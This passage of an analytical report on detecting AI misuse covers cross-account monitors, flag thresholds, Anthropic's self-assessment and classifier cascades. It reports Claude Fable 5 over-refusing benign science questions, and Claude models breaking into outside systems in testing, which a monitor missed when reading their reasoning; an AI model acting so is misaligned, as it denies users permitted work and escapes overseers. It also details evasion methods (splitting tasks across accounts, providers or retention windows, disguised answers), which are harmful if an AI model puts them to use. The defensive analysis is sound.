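The brackets stand for a product that increases with the similarity of the two lists. If even the closest centre is too different from the request, the monitor opens a new cluster. Otherwise, the request joins the existing cluster, which keeps its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates. The request gets a second check if its own score is high, or if the cluster's highest scores total more than a set limit and enough of them are individually suspicious. In that check, a language model reads the request with related ones from other accounts and decides whether to allow it. About 99% of the traffic has almost no added delay.

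The researchers tested the monitor on an attack in which one agent split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gave them to other agents in separate accounts. The researchers hid these conversations among harmless ones from programming agents and web chats. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
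|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helps, but the monitor that read one context at a time still caught more than half of the campaigns, so at least some of the sub-tasks looked suspicious on their own. Linking also produces false alarms. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer than that in real traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of linking shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

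Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changes in wording could spread one attack over neighbouring clusters, so the researchers made the monitor retrieve evidence from several clusters. They also found that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts.

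This kind of monitor works best when an attacker sends similar requests repeatedly. The phishing requests have little in common, so a payroll notice and a script for copying files would probably end up in different clusters if they came from different accounts.

*TwinGate* (2026) presents another defence that works without account data. The defence tries to represent each request's purpose, retrieves earlier requests with a matching purpose and applies the decisions made on them to the new request. Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version, which blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary, unrelated traffic when they set its threshold to avoid blocking benign requests that resembled pieces of an attack.

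### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's system for finding account-level problems uses hierarchical summarisation, which means it summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. If an account has 1,000 interactions of 5,000 tokens each, the full text is 5 million tokens, too many for most models to read at once. Summaries of 100 tokens each would total only 100,000 tokens.

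Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of what the method can find. Summaries suit that problem well because a thousand political comments in the voices of different invented people stand out in a way that a single comment doesn't, and even a brief summary would probably mention the invented people. Phishing is harder to detect from summaries because they can easily leave out that a page saves what people enter.

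Anthropic also looks for spikes in an account's activity compared with typical use, and it has a separate tool that groups conversations from many users by topic. *Building safeguards for Claude* gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of these methods, so they can't be compared with the academic monitors.

OpenAI says it focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on isolated interactions. This is reasonable because a single sub-task can prove little, but the statement leaves out how OpenAI decides which interactions form a pattern.

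### When an account is not a person

Scoring by account relies on the assumption that each account has one user. At a large company, a web designer, a personnel officer and an IT administrator may all use the same account, and between them they may request every component of a phishing kit in an ordinary week. Sun and colleagues showed that a monitor that pooled all users' requests stopped every attack only by also blocking about 22% of the benign requests for the same components, even with exact information about which component each request supplied.

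OpenAI lets customers send a stable identifier for each of their users. The provider could then keep a separate score for each employee, as long as the customer assigns the identifiers correctly.

Weak identity checks cause the opposite problem by letting one person have many accounts, and both problems can occur together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) discusses campaigns that Anthropic reported. They involved copying a model's abilities rather than harmful sub-tasks, but the difficulty of linking accounts is similar. The largest campaign ran more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months. All the accounts used one fixed prompt, which revealed that they were connected. Another operation was a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to the provider. It sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts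 in ten days. That is about six per account per day, which is not unusual, and the requests in each account may come from unrelated people.

The same study considers an active test in which the provider slows down a group of suspicious accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. An honest team that had set up backup accounts also triggered the test 82% to 98% of the time. The test also needs twelve weekly periods, by which time a phishing attack would be long over.

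A more ordinary solution is to make identities harder to replace. *Magnet* suggests linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints or internet addresses. In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues argue that opening new accounts takes an attacker time and money and may leave traces, and that providers could verify customers' identities as banks do. They cite the GTG-1002 case as evidence that acting against accounts can work, but acknowledge that Anthropic didn't specify how the activity was spread across identities. Stricter checks would require honest users to give up some privacy, and people without the right documents might lose access.

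### Detection depends on what the provider keeps

A monitor can't link a request to a record that the provider has deleted. Suppose the provider in the phishing example deletes everything after 30 days. On day 49 it still has the requests from days 25, 37 and 49. Their scores add up to 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 1.15, which is below the limit of 1.2, so the stronger model never reads them and the account gets no flag. An attacker can therefore escape the monitor by spreading out requests that it would have caught if they had all been made within a month.

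The provider could delete the text but keep a compact record for longer. An inventory like Magnet's needs only one bit per component, and a score needs a single number. But then a reviewer couldn't check whether the original requests justified the record, and the user couldn't easily challenge it. Keeping old scores forever would also prolong false suspicions.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their data. The provider can still check each request and any earlier messages the customer's application sends with it. But if each sub-task arrives in a new conversation, the provider has no history to retrieve. Whether it may keep even a score depends on the agreement. The customer could keep its own records and run a stateful monitor on them to protect itself from a dishonest employee or user, but this wouldn't help if the customer itself were dishonest.

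### Sub-tasks sent to different providers

Even if a company records every request it receives, it will miss part of an attack spread across several companies. Suppose the requests from days 1, 25 and 49 go to one company and those from days 13 and 37 go to another. The sums are 0.95 and 0.65, so neither company calls its stronger model. Jones and colleagues showed in an experiment that an attacker can succeed by combining a strong model and a weak one. *Magnet* leaves attacks that send each sub-task to a different company's model to future work, but predicts that they would succeed more often than the attacks it tested.

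Providers can share signals with each other, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic compares outside threat data, such as industry reports and open-source repositories, with its internal systems, and it publishes reports on the misuse it finds. If one company publishes an internet address or a distinctive prompt from an attack, another can search its own traffic for it. Anthropic also checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material, which any company with access to the same databases could do.

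These signals work because they are suspicious wherever they appear. A request for a sign-in page isn't suspicious in itself, and a provider could hardly send its competitors a list of everyone who had made one. Companies could instead share account identifiers, such as a payment card linked to a confirmed attack, but someone would first have to detect the attack from partial records. In its account, Anthropic describes using outside information to find misuse, but doesn't report a case in which providers combined harmless-looking requests to find an attack that none could have found alone.

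## Deciding when to flag a conversation

The provider has to decide how high a monitor's score must be before the system flags a conversation. This is difficult mostly because misuse is rare. Even if a monitor catches nearly every attack and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, more than 99% of its flags in ordinary traffic can be wrong.

### What a mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, B the benefit of flagging a harmful conversation, and C the cost of flagging a harmless one. On average, a flag is worth raising when

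p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If catching an attack does 99 times as much good as a false flag does harm, the threshold for flagging a conversation is a 1% chance of an attack. If it does 9,999 times as much good, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A provider should therefore require less evidence to flag a conversation for weapons than for spam.

Nobody can put exact numbers on B and C, but Anthropic reasons in a similar way about the classifiers that block requests to its models. The classifiers have what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", which takes in some benign requests and some low-risk ones with both good and bad uses. A wider margin blocks more honest users but gives more assurance that harmful requests won't get through. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public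 model we’ve ever seen* attributes this to Fable 5's hacking ability, which without safeguards would match that of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public.

That caution led to false positives. When Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a fallback to a less capable model, though it later got a normal response. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped more than a third of the questions. Yet counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The false positive rate can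 be low on average and still be very high for biologists and chemists.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

The formula for p requires a calibrated probability, which a monitor's score usually isn't. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the conversations that score 80% are harmful. Developers often train and test monitors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, which makes the scores far too high for live traffic.

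Bayes' rule gives the correction. If π is the share of live conversations that are harmful, and the classifier learned from equal numbers of both kinds, then

real odds = odds according to the score × π / (1 − π)

A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that a conversation is harmful. But if the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, and only one live conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the real odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. This correction assumes that live harmful and harmless conversations otherwise resemble the training examples, which may not be true of real attacks.

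Since π is hard to know, a provider can set the threshold without estimating any probabilities:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, say 100,000.
2. Run the monitor on all of them and sort them by score.
3. Choose the share of harmless conversations that the system may flag, say 0.1%.
4. Put the threshold at the 100th-highest score.
5. Measure recall at that threshold on a separate collection of known attacks.

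The sample will contain some real misuse, about ten conversations if one in 10,000 is harmful, and a good monitor would score most of them near the top. Someone should read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones, or the threshold will be slightly too high.

A small sample gives an unreliable threshold. With 100,000 conversations, 100 exceed the threshold, and chance variation would typically put the true false-positive rate between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 10,000 conversations, only ten exceed it, and the true rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.15%.

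Coarse scores cause a different problem. If a monitor rates conversations from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 2% of the harmless ones, no threshold can lower its false-positive rate to 0.1%. Several of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had no usable threshold for this reason. Averaging several answers or using the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" gives finer scores.

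The threshold also goes out of date. If a security company becomes a customer, its staff will send thousands of requests about break-ins and stolen passwords, and a threshold that suited the old traffic will produce many more false flags. The provider needs a new sample whenever its customers, products or models change much, and may also need a separate threshold for each type of use.

### One million conversations

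In a hypothetical example, a provider handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

- Of the 100 harmful conversations, the monitor flags 94.
- Of the 999,900 harmless ones, it flags 1%, or 9,999.
- Its precision is 94 / (94 + 9,999), or about 0.9%.

Fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct. The next table shows the effect of a lower false-positive rate, and how long people would need to read all the flagged conversations at five minutes each.

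| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 94 | 100 | 48.5% | 16 hours |

Cutting false positives tenfold makes precision nearly ten times higher. With perfect recall, the monitor would catch six more attacks, but its precision would still be just under 1%. So when attacks are this rare, a developer who wants reliable flags should work on reducing false positives first.

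The table holds recall at 94%, which is optimistic because a higher threshold would also miss more attacks. If recall dropped to 60% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be 5.7% and 40 of the 100 attacks would go unflagged.

The number of flags a provider can handle also limits the false-positive rate it can accept. If its staff can read 1,000 conversations out of every million, and 94 of those are true flags, the false-positive rate can't exceed 906 in 999,900, or about 0.09%. An automated second check raises this limit because it can process far more conversations than people can. A provider with too many flags can also rank them and read from the top, but then the real threshold changes with the workload, so a conversation that staff would read on a quiet day may go unread on a busy one.

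Published figures from real use show the same low precision. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports a test of a detector that the data company ran on its own internal agent sessions. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

The precision was 3.4%, or 8% if every unclear case is counted as real. Some of the confirmed cases were agents that had exceeded their instructions, so the precision for misuse by people was even lower. Most of the false flags were on work that mechanically resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context, which suggests that a higher threshold would not have cleanly separated real cases from false flags.

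Reviewers can rule out many false flags by checking who sent the messages before reading the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic later searched those chats for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message that a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine in a million. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

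The sender's role explained 95% of these flags, but the role is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in the group where such a person would have been hardest to notice.

### What a useful flag records

A bare score tells the next person or model almost nothing about what to look for. Take the conversation in which a user has asked for a payroll notice, a sign-in page, code that saves what people enter, and finally an email to all staff. A useful flag on it might record the following:

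| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The page stores passwords, and the user now wants to send staff a link to it |
| Harm category | Fraud (phishing) |
| Priority | High, because the emails may go out next |
| Model refused | No |
| Messages concerned | Requests 2, 3 and 4, with the replies |

The reason gives the next checker something specific to confirm or rule out. Here, the checker could look for a sign that the user works for the company. The category determines which policy applies and who should review the case.

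The priority of a flagged conversation should depend on how severe the harm could be as well as how probable it is. A conversation with a 20% chance of being a real attempt to build a weapon should be reviewed before one that is almost certainly spam. If a system combines severity and probability into a single score, a reviewer can't tell whether a middling score means that minor harm is likely or that severe harm is possible but unlikely.

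Whether the model refused matters because it separates the user's conduct from the model's. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. This advice was written for people who test models, but it applies equally to flags. If the model answered a harmful request, the attacker may already be using the answer. If it refused a harmful request, review is less urgent, but the provider has still learned something about the user. If it refused a harmless request, the model made the mistake.

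The list of messages is especially important for a decomposition attack. If a flag pointed only to the request for a bulk email, a reviewer would see an ordinary request and might well dismiss it. Snowflake's detector keeps an identifier for each event so that a reviewer can trace a finding to its evidence. It also records which version of the policy sent each item to the second stage. When the model crashes or produces malformed output, the detector records a failure instead of a benign result, so that a failed check doesn't look like a clean conversation.

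### Flags on exchanges, conversations and accounts

A flag on an exchange means that one prompt and its response look harmful. A flag on a conversation can rest on messages that are harmless individually but look harmful together. A flag on an account is a claim about a customer's conduct over time. It needs the strongest evidence because it can affect everything that customer does later.

The provider also can't simply pass flags upwards, from exchange to conversation to account, because false positives add up. If a check wrongly flags a share f of harmless items and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among n harmless items is

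1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1% per exchange, a harmless conversation of 20 exchanges has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged. If f is 1% per conversation, a harmless user with 500 conversations has a 99.3% chance of at least one false flag. A rule that flagged an account after any flagged conversation would therefore flag nearly every heavy user. Running several classifiers side by side, as Anthropic does for different types of harm, raises the chance of a false flag in the same way.

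In practice, the mistakes aren't independent, because the same legitimate work can trigger false flags repeatedly. A security engineer, for example, may get one every day. Fewer honest accounts are affected than if the mistakes were independent, but some collect many flags, so a count alone isn't a safe basis for flagging an account either. The reasons for the flags have to differ, or together suggest something worse than each does alone.

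Earlier confirmed misuse is much better evidence. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 94 in the illustration above. For a random conversation, that raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 0.9%. If one conversation in 100 from a previous offender is harmful, the same flag raises the probability from 1% to 49%. Anthropic says it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and this is a good argument for doing so. The provider should count only confirmed violations, because if it counted flags, the greater sensitivity would produce more flags, which would seem to justify keeping the sensitivity high.

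Some flags apply to a group of requests rather than the whole account. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service that Anthropic opened to eligible business customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026. It looks for patterns across many requests and, when it finds a risk, creates a Safety Case with the harm category, the case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The transcripts stay in storage that the customer controls. The customer's security team reads them and reports to Anthropic, which receives data about the monitoring but not the prompts or responses.

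This offers a way to link requests from customers who don't let the provider keep their data. But a dishonest customer would be reviewing its own case, and Anthropic could check the customer's report only against the category and the identifiers.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic has run a flagging system of an unusual kind since June 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described it that October. Instead of sending a conversation to a separate monitor, the system asks the model that has just taken part in it:

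1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction that the user doesn't see, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation".
3. Claude writes a compact verdict. It states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm that is, how high a priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused. One sentence explains what led to the verdict.
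4. The system keeps the verdict for monitoring and later review, and the user carries on without interruption.

The model answers the question after every response, considering the whole conversation so far. Self-assessment therefore resembles Chen and colleagues' cumulative monitor, except that it also covers the model's replies. It should be able to connect a request for a sign-in page with a later request for a bulk email. If the requests are made in separate conversations, another system will have to combine the verdicts.

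The method takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. The KV cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written, so Claude only has to process the added instruction and write the verdict. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report from Prothom Alo, puts the addition at ten tokens per check and less than 2% of total compute. Ten tokens would hardly fit a verdict with an explanation, so that figure presumably describes the usual case, in which Claude finds nothing wrong.

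Prothom Alo compares this with an increase of about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which must be the first Constitutional Classifiers. The comparison slightly favors self-assessment, because Anthropic's newer design, which starts with an activation probe, needs much less compute. The newer design can also stop an answer, which self-assessment can't do.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system covers a large part of Claude's worldwide traffic and every Claude model released since Fable 5. It flags conversations for investigation and leaves blocking to Anthropic's real-time safeguards. Anthropic says it collects no additional data this way, but it may keep flagged conversations for investigation under its existing policies. Even a false flag can therefore affect a user, because staff may read a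 conversation they would not otherwise have opened.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers. For example, Prothom Alo reports that in August the system identified more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer. Anthropic reported them to the authorities. Even a monitor with low precision can expose abuse on that scale, because false positives alone are unlikely to produce so many flags of one kind from one customer.

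Self-assessment can also recognise harms that were left out of the model's training. Researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of such cases, according to Prothom Alo. A guard model with a fixed list of categories would have more trouble with a harm outside that list. However, Claude had surely learned a lot about fraud from the rest of its training, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a type of misuse that nobody has yet described.

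### Agreement is not recall

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a model that has detailed instructions and uses more compute. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it treated as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% is the share of the stronger classifier's flagged conversations that self-assessment also flags. It isn't recall, because the stronger classifier misses some harmful conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It may also catch anywhere from none to all of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall could be anywhere from 62.4% to 82.4%.

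The stronger classifier also flags some harmless conversations, and when self-assessment correctly leaves one of these unflagged, it is counted as a miss. The 1% figure has the same weakness if the researchers treated every conversation that the stronger classifier left unflagged as harmless. Some of the supposed false positives would then probably be real misuse, since self-assessment has found misuse that other methods overlooked.

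More seriously, both checks may miss the same attacks. If the stronger classifier is also a Claude model, a well-disguised series of sub-tasks could get past both, and their agreement would stay high. The 94% for high-priority conversations is encouraging, but severe cases may also be the most obvious ones. Both checks might give a careful decomposition attack a low priority, or not flag it at all. To measure recall properly, Anthropic would need attacks whose purpose it knew from another source, such as its own testers or confirmed criminal cases.

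The example with one million conversations used 94% and 1% as if they were recall and a true false-positive rate, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of self-assessment's precision. It does show that the priority score is necessary, because at a 1% false-positive rate, every million harmless conversations produce about 10,000 flags, and people can read only a small fraction of them.

### Should a model judge its own conversation?

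One argument in favour comes from *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which argues that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful general models should be better at it. It also finds that leading models lack what it calls metacognitive coherence, meaning roughly that they may answer requests they would label harmful if asked. If so, asking the model a separate question after it answers can bring out knowledge that it had but didn't act on. Zhang and colleagues add that the assessments improve whenever the model does, whereas a provider has to upgrade a separate monitor deliberately.

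O’Shei (2026) makes the main objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. If a prompt has persuaded a model to cooperate, that prompt is still in the conversation when the same model has to assess it. A small guard model understands less, but it hasn't been cooperating with the attacker. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, the attackers told Claude that they were running defensive security tests. If Claude believed this while doing the work, it might well believe it again when assessing the conversation and report an authorised test.

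A model's own reasoning can have a similar effect on a judge. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes Anthropic's study of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during testing. A monitor flagged 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. That monitor was looking for misconduct by the model, not by a user, but a justification that persuades a separate monitor could presumably also persuade the model that wrote it.

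Simple favouritism seems to be a smaller danger. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, but for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But a label naming Claude as the author is a much weaker influence than a long conversation full of an attacker's explanations, so the test doesn't answer O'Shei's objection.

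The record of refusals could help answer that question. A model that has refused a request has already identified it as harmful and should have no trouble flagging it. The conversations in which the model complied are harder to flag and more dangerous. If self-assessment agreed with the stronger classifier on nearly all refused conversations but far fewer of the answered ones, a single combined agreement rate would hide the difference.

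Results for deliberate attacks suggest that the weakness is real. Attacks reportedly succeed 79% of the time without safeguards, 54% with self-assessment alone and 25% with a dedicated blocker. Self-assessment doesn't stop any answers, so the 54% presumably counts flagged attacks as failures. If so, self-assessment catches about 32% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (25 of every 79), and the blocker stops about 68% (54 of every 79). That 32% is far below the 78% agreement that Zhang and colleagues found, although the two figures measure different things.

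The comparison also makes self-assessment look more protective than it is. Of 100 attempts, 79 would otherwise get a harmful answer. With self-assessment, all 79 still get one and 25 of them are flagged afterwards, whereas with the blocker only 25 get an answer. If one answer is enough to do serious harm, as with instructions for a weapon, a flag after the response comes too late and the provider has to rely on the blocker.

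Flags are more useful against an attacker who has to keep coming back. If each successful attempt had an independent 32% chance of being flagged, an attacker who needed ten would have only about a 2% chance of never being flagged. But attackers will reuse a cover story that works, and a story that gets past the model once is likely to get past it again, so the real chance of escaping notice is higher.

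## How a flag changes the checks on later responses

A provider can act on a flag immediately as well as send the conversation to a reviewer, who may not see it until the next day and can't take back answers already given. It can run a more accurate classifier, give the monitor more of the user's history, make the model refuse more readily, or send the request to a less capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI between them use all four methods.

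### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The first Constitutional Classifiers, built by Sharma and colleagues, checked the prompt and the answer separately, without comparing them. Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model put it back together. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

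Both methods make the model less useful to the attacker. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 32.3% under one attack of this kind and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by these drops, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the model's response together with the prompt that produced it:

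1. It reads the prompt alone and gives it a score.
2. If the score is low enough, the protected model starts to answer.
3. As the model writes, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, each time in the context of the conversation so far.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, the system blocks the rest of the answer.

The classifier stores its computation on text it has already read, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every batch.

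A question split into pieces is hard to recognise, but the model has to reassemble it before answering. Cunningham and colleagues found that the attack often becomes detectable at that point, because the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. A disguised answer is easier to recognise because the prompt has to tell the model how to disguise it, and the exchange classifier reads that instruction.

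The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the existing input classifier, which Anthropic had trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and continued running it on the exchange after the answer began. The new design needed about 50% more computation because the older system had used a smaller model to check the answers.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade can reduce this cost because most exchanges don't need the better classifier. Let c₁ be the cost of checking one exchange with the first stage, c₂ the cost with the second stage, and e the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is then

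c = c₁ + e × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the second stage was a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage was about a third of the second's size and cost, and it escalated roughly 10% of the traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade's average cost per exchange is c = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that cost, which is the share the researchers report.

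By the same formula, halving the escalated share would cut total compute by only about 12%, because the small classifier still reads everything. In their final system, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced that classifier with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute.

| Design | First stage, c₁ | Escalated share, e | Average cost, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second classifier reads everything | None | 100% | 1.000 |
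| Small classifier first | 0.333 | 10% | 0.433 |
| Probe first | About 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

Replacing the small classifier with the probe should reduce the cascade's compute by a factor of 0.433 / 0.055 ≈ 7.9, and the researchers report a roughly eightfold reduction.

The formula slightly overestimates the cascade's part in an earlier saving. The system with the small classifier in front needed 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from updating the second-stage classifier. That leaves a factor of 5.4 / 3 = 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 2.3. The computation figures and shares in the paper are approximate, which may explain the difference.

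A cascade saves computation but can lower recall, since the second stage can't catch an exchange that it never receives. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal collections. They could set it this low because a false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check. A system that refused everything its first stage flagged would have refused one request in ten.

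### Combining the probe and the classifier

When the probe in the final system escalates an exchange, the second stage doesn't overrule it. The system combines the raw scores of both:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose a chemistry student's question gets +3 from the probe, equivalent to a 95% probability of harm, and −4 from the classifier, equivalent to 2%. The classifier's score offsets the probe's, so the combined score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, or about 46%. If the classifier had given +2 instead, the combined score would be 2.55, or 93%.

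Averaging helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. Let the random errors in both scores have the same spread s, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The error in an equal average then has the spread

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If the two scores' errors always coincide (ρ = 1), the average is no more accurate than either score. If s is the spread of each score's errors, the spread of the average's errors falls to 0.87s at ρ = 0.5 and 0.71s at ρ = 0. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give almost the same results as equal weights.

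A probe and a text classifier may make different errors, because the probe uses the protected model's activations and the classifier uses the text. On the collection of attacks by human testers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are.

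In that test, a cascade of probe and classifier beat the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. To save that much, the probe can escalate only about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. On live traffic it escalated 5.5%, so the cascade uses closer to an eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to many forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

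| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computation | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

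Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and it took 30 hours to find. The system's design greatly reduces computation. The ranking by robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the exchange classifier had been as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, it would still have had two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The same comparison between the final system, with its single vulnerability, and the separate classifiers gives about 15%.

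The most serious attacks show the same pattern. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the system with separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours. One method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none did against either cascade. However, expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. The test conditions also differed, because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the rewards and the questions before testing the cascades.

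Most of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports must have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training data or different thresholds. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the first published system to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Both intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one.

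The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. They used a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. Of every million requests, the probe would have escalated about 55,000 to the second stage, which would have refused about 500. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all refusals, so some of the 500 may have been real attempts to get weapons information.

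### Weapons questions and ordinary sub-tasks

All of these tests use questions about weapons, whose answers are dangerous in themselves, so they don't measure how well the system detects harmless-looking sub-tasks that a person or program gives a model. A forbidden question scattered through one prompt may resemble a decomposition attack, but the attacker still needs a forbidden answer, which the exchange classifier can recognise. A payroll notice or a sign-in page still looks like ordinary work even when the classifier reads it alongside the request.

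The classifier reads the whole conversation, so it could in principle connect the notice with the page, but Cunningham and colleagues trained it to recognise weapons information, not phishing. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic extended the classifiers to hacking, including reconnaissance and other steps of an attack besides the break-in. This should catch more sub-tasks of a cyberattack, as long as they look like hacking. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

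### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

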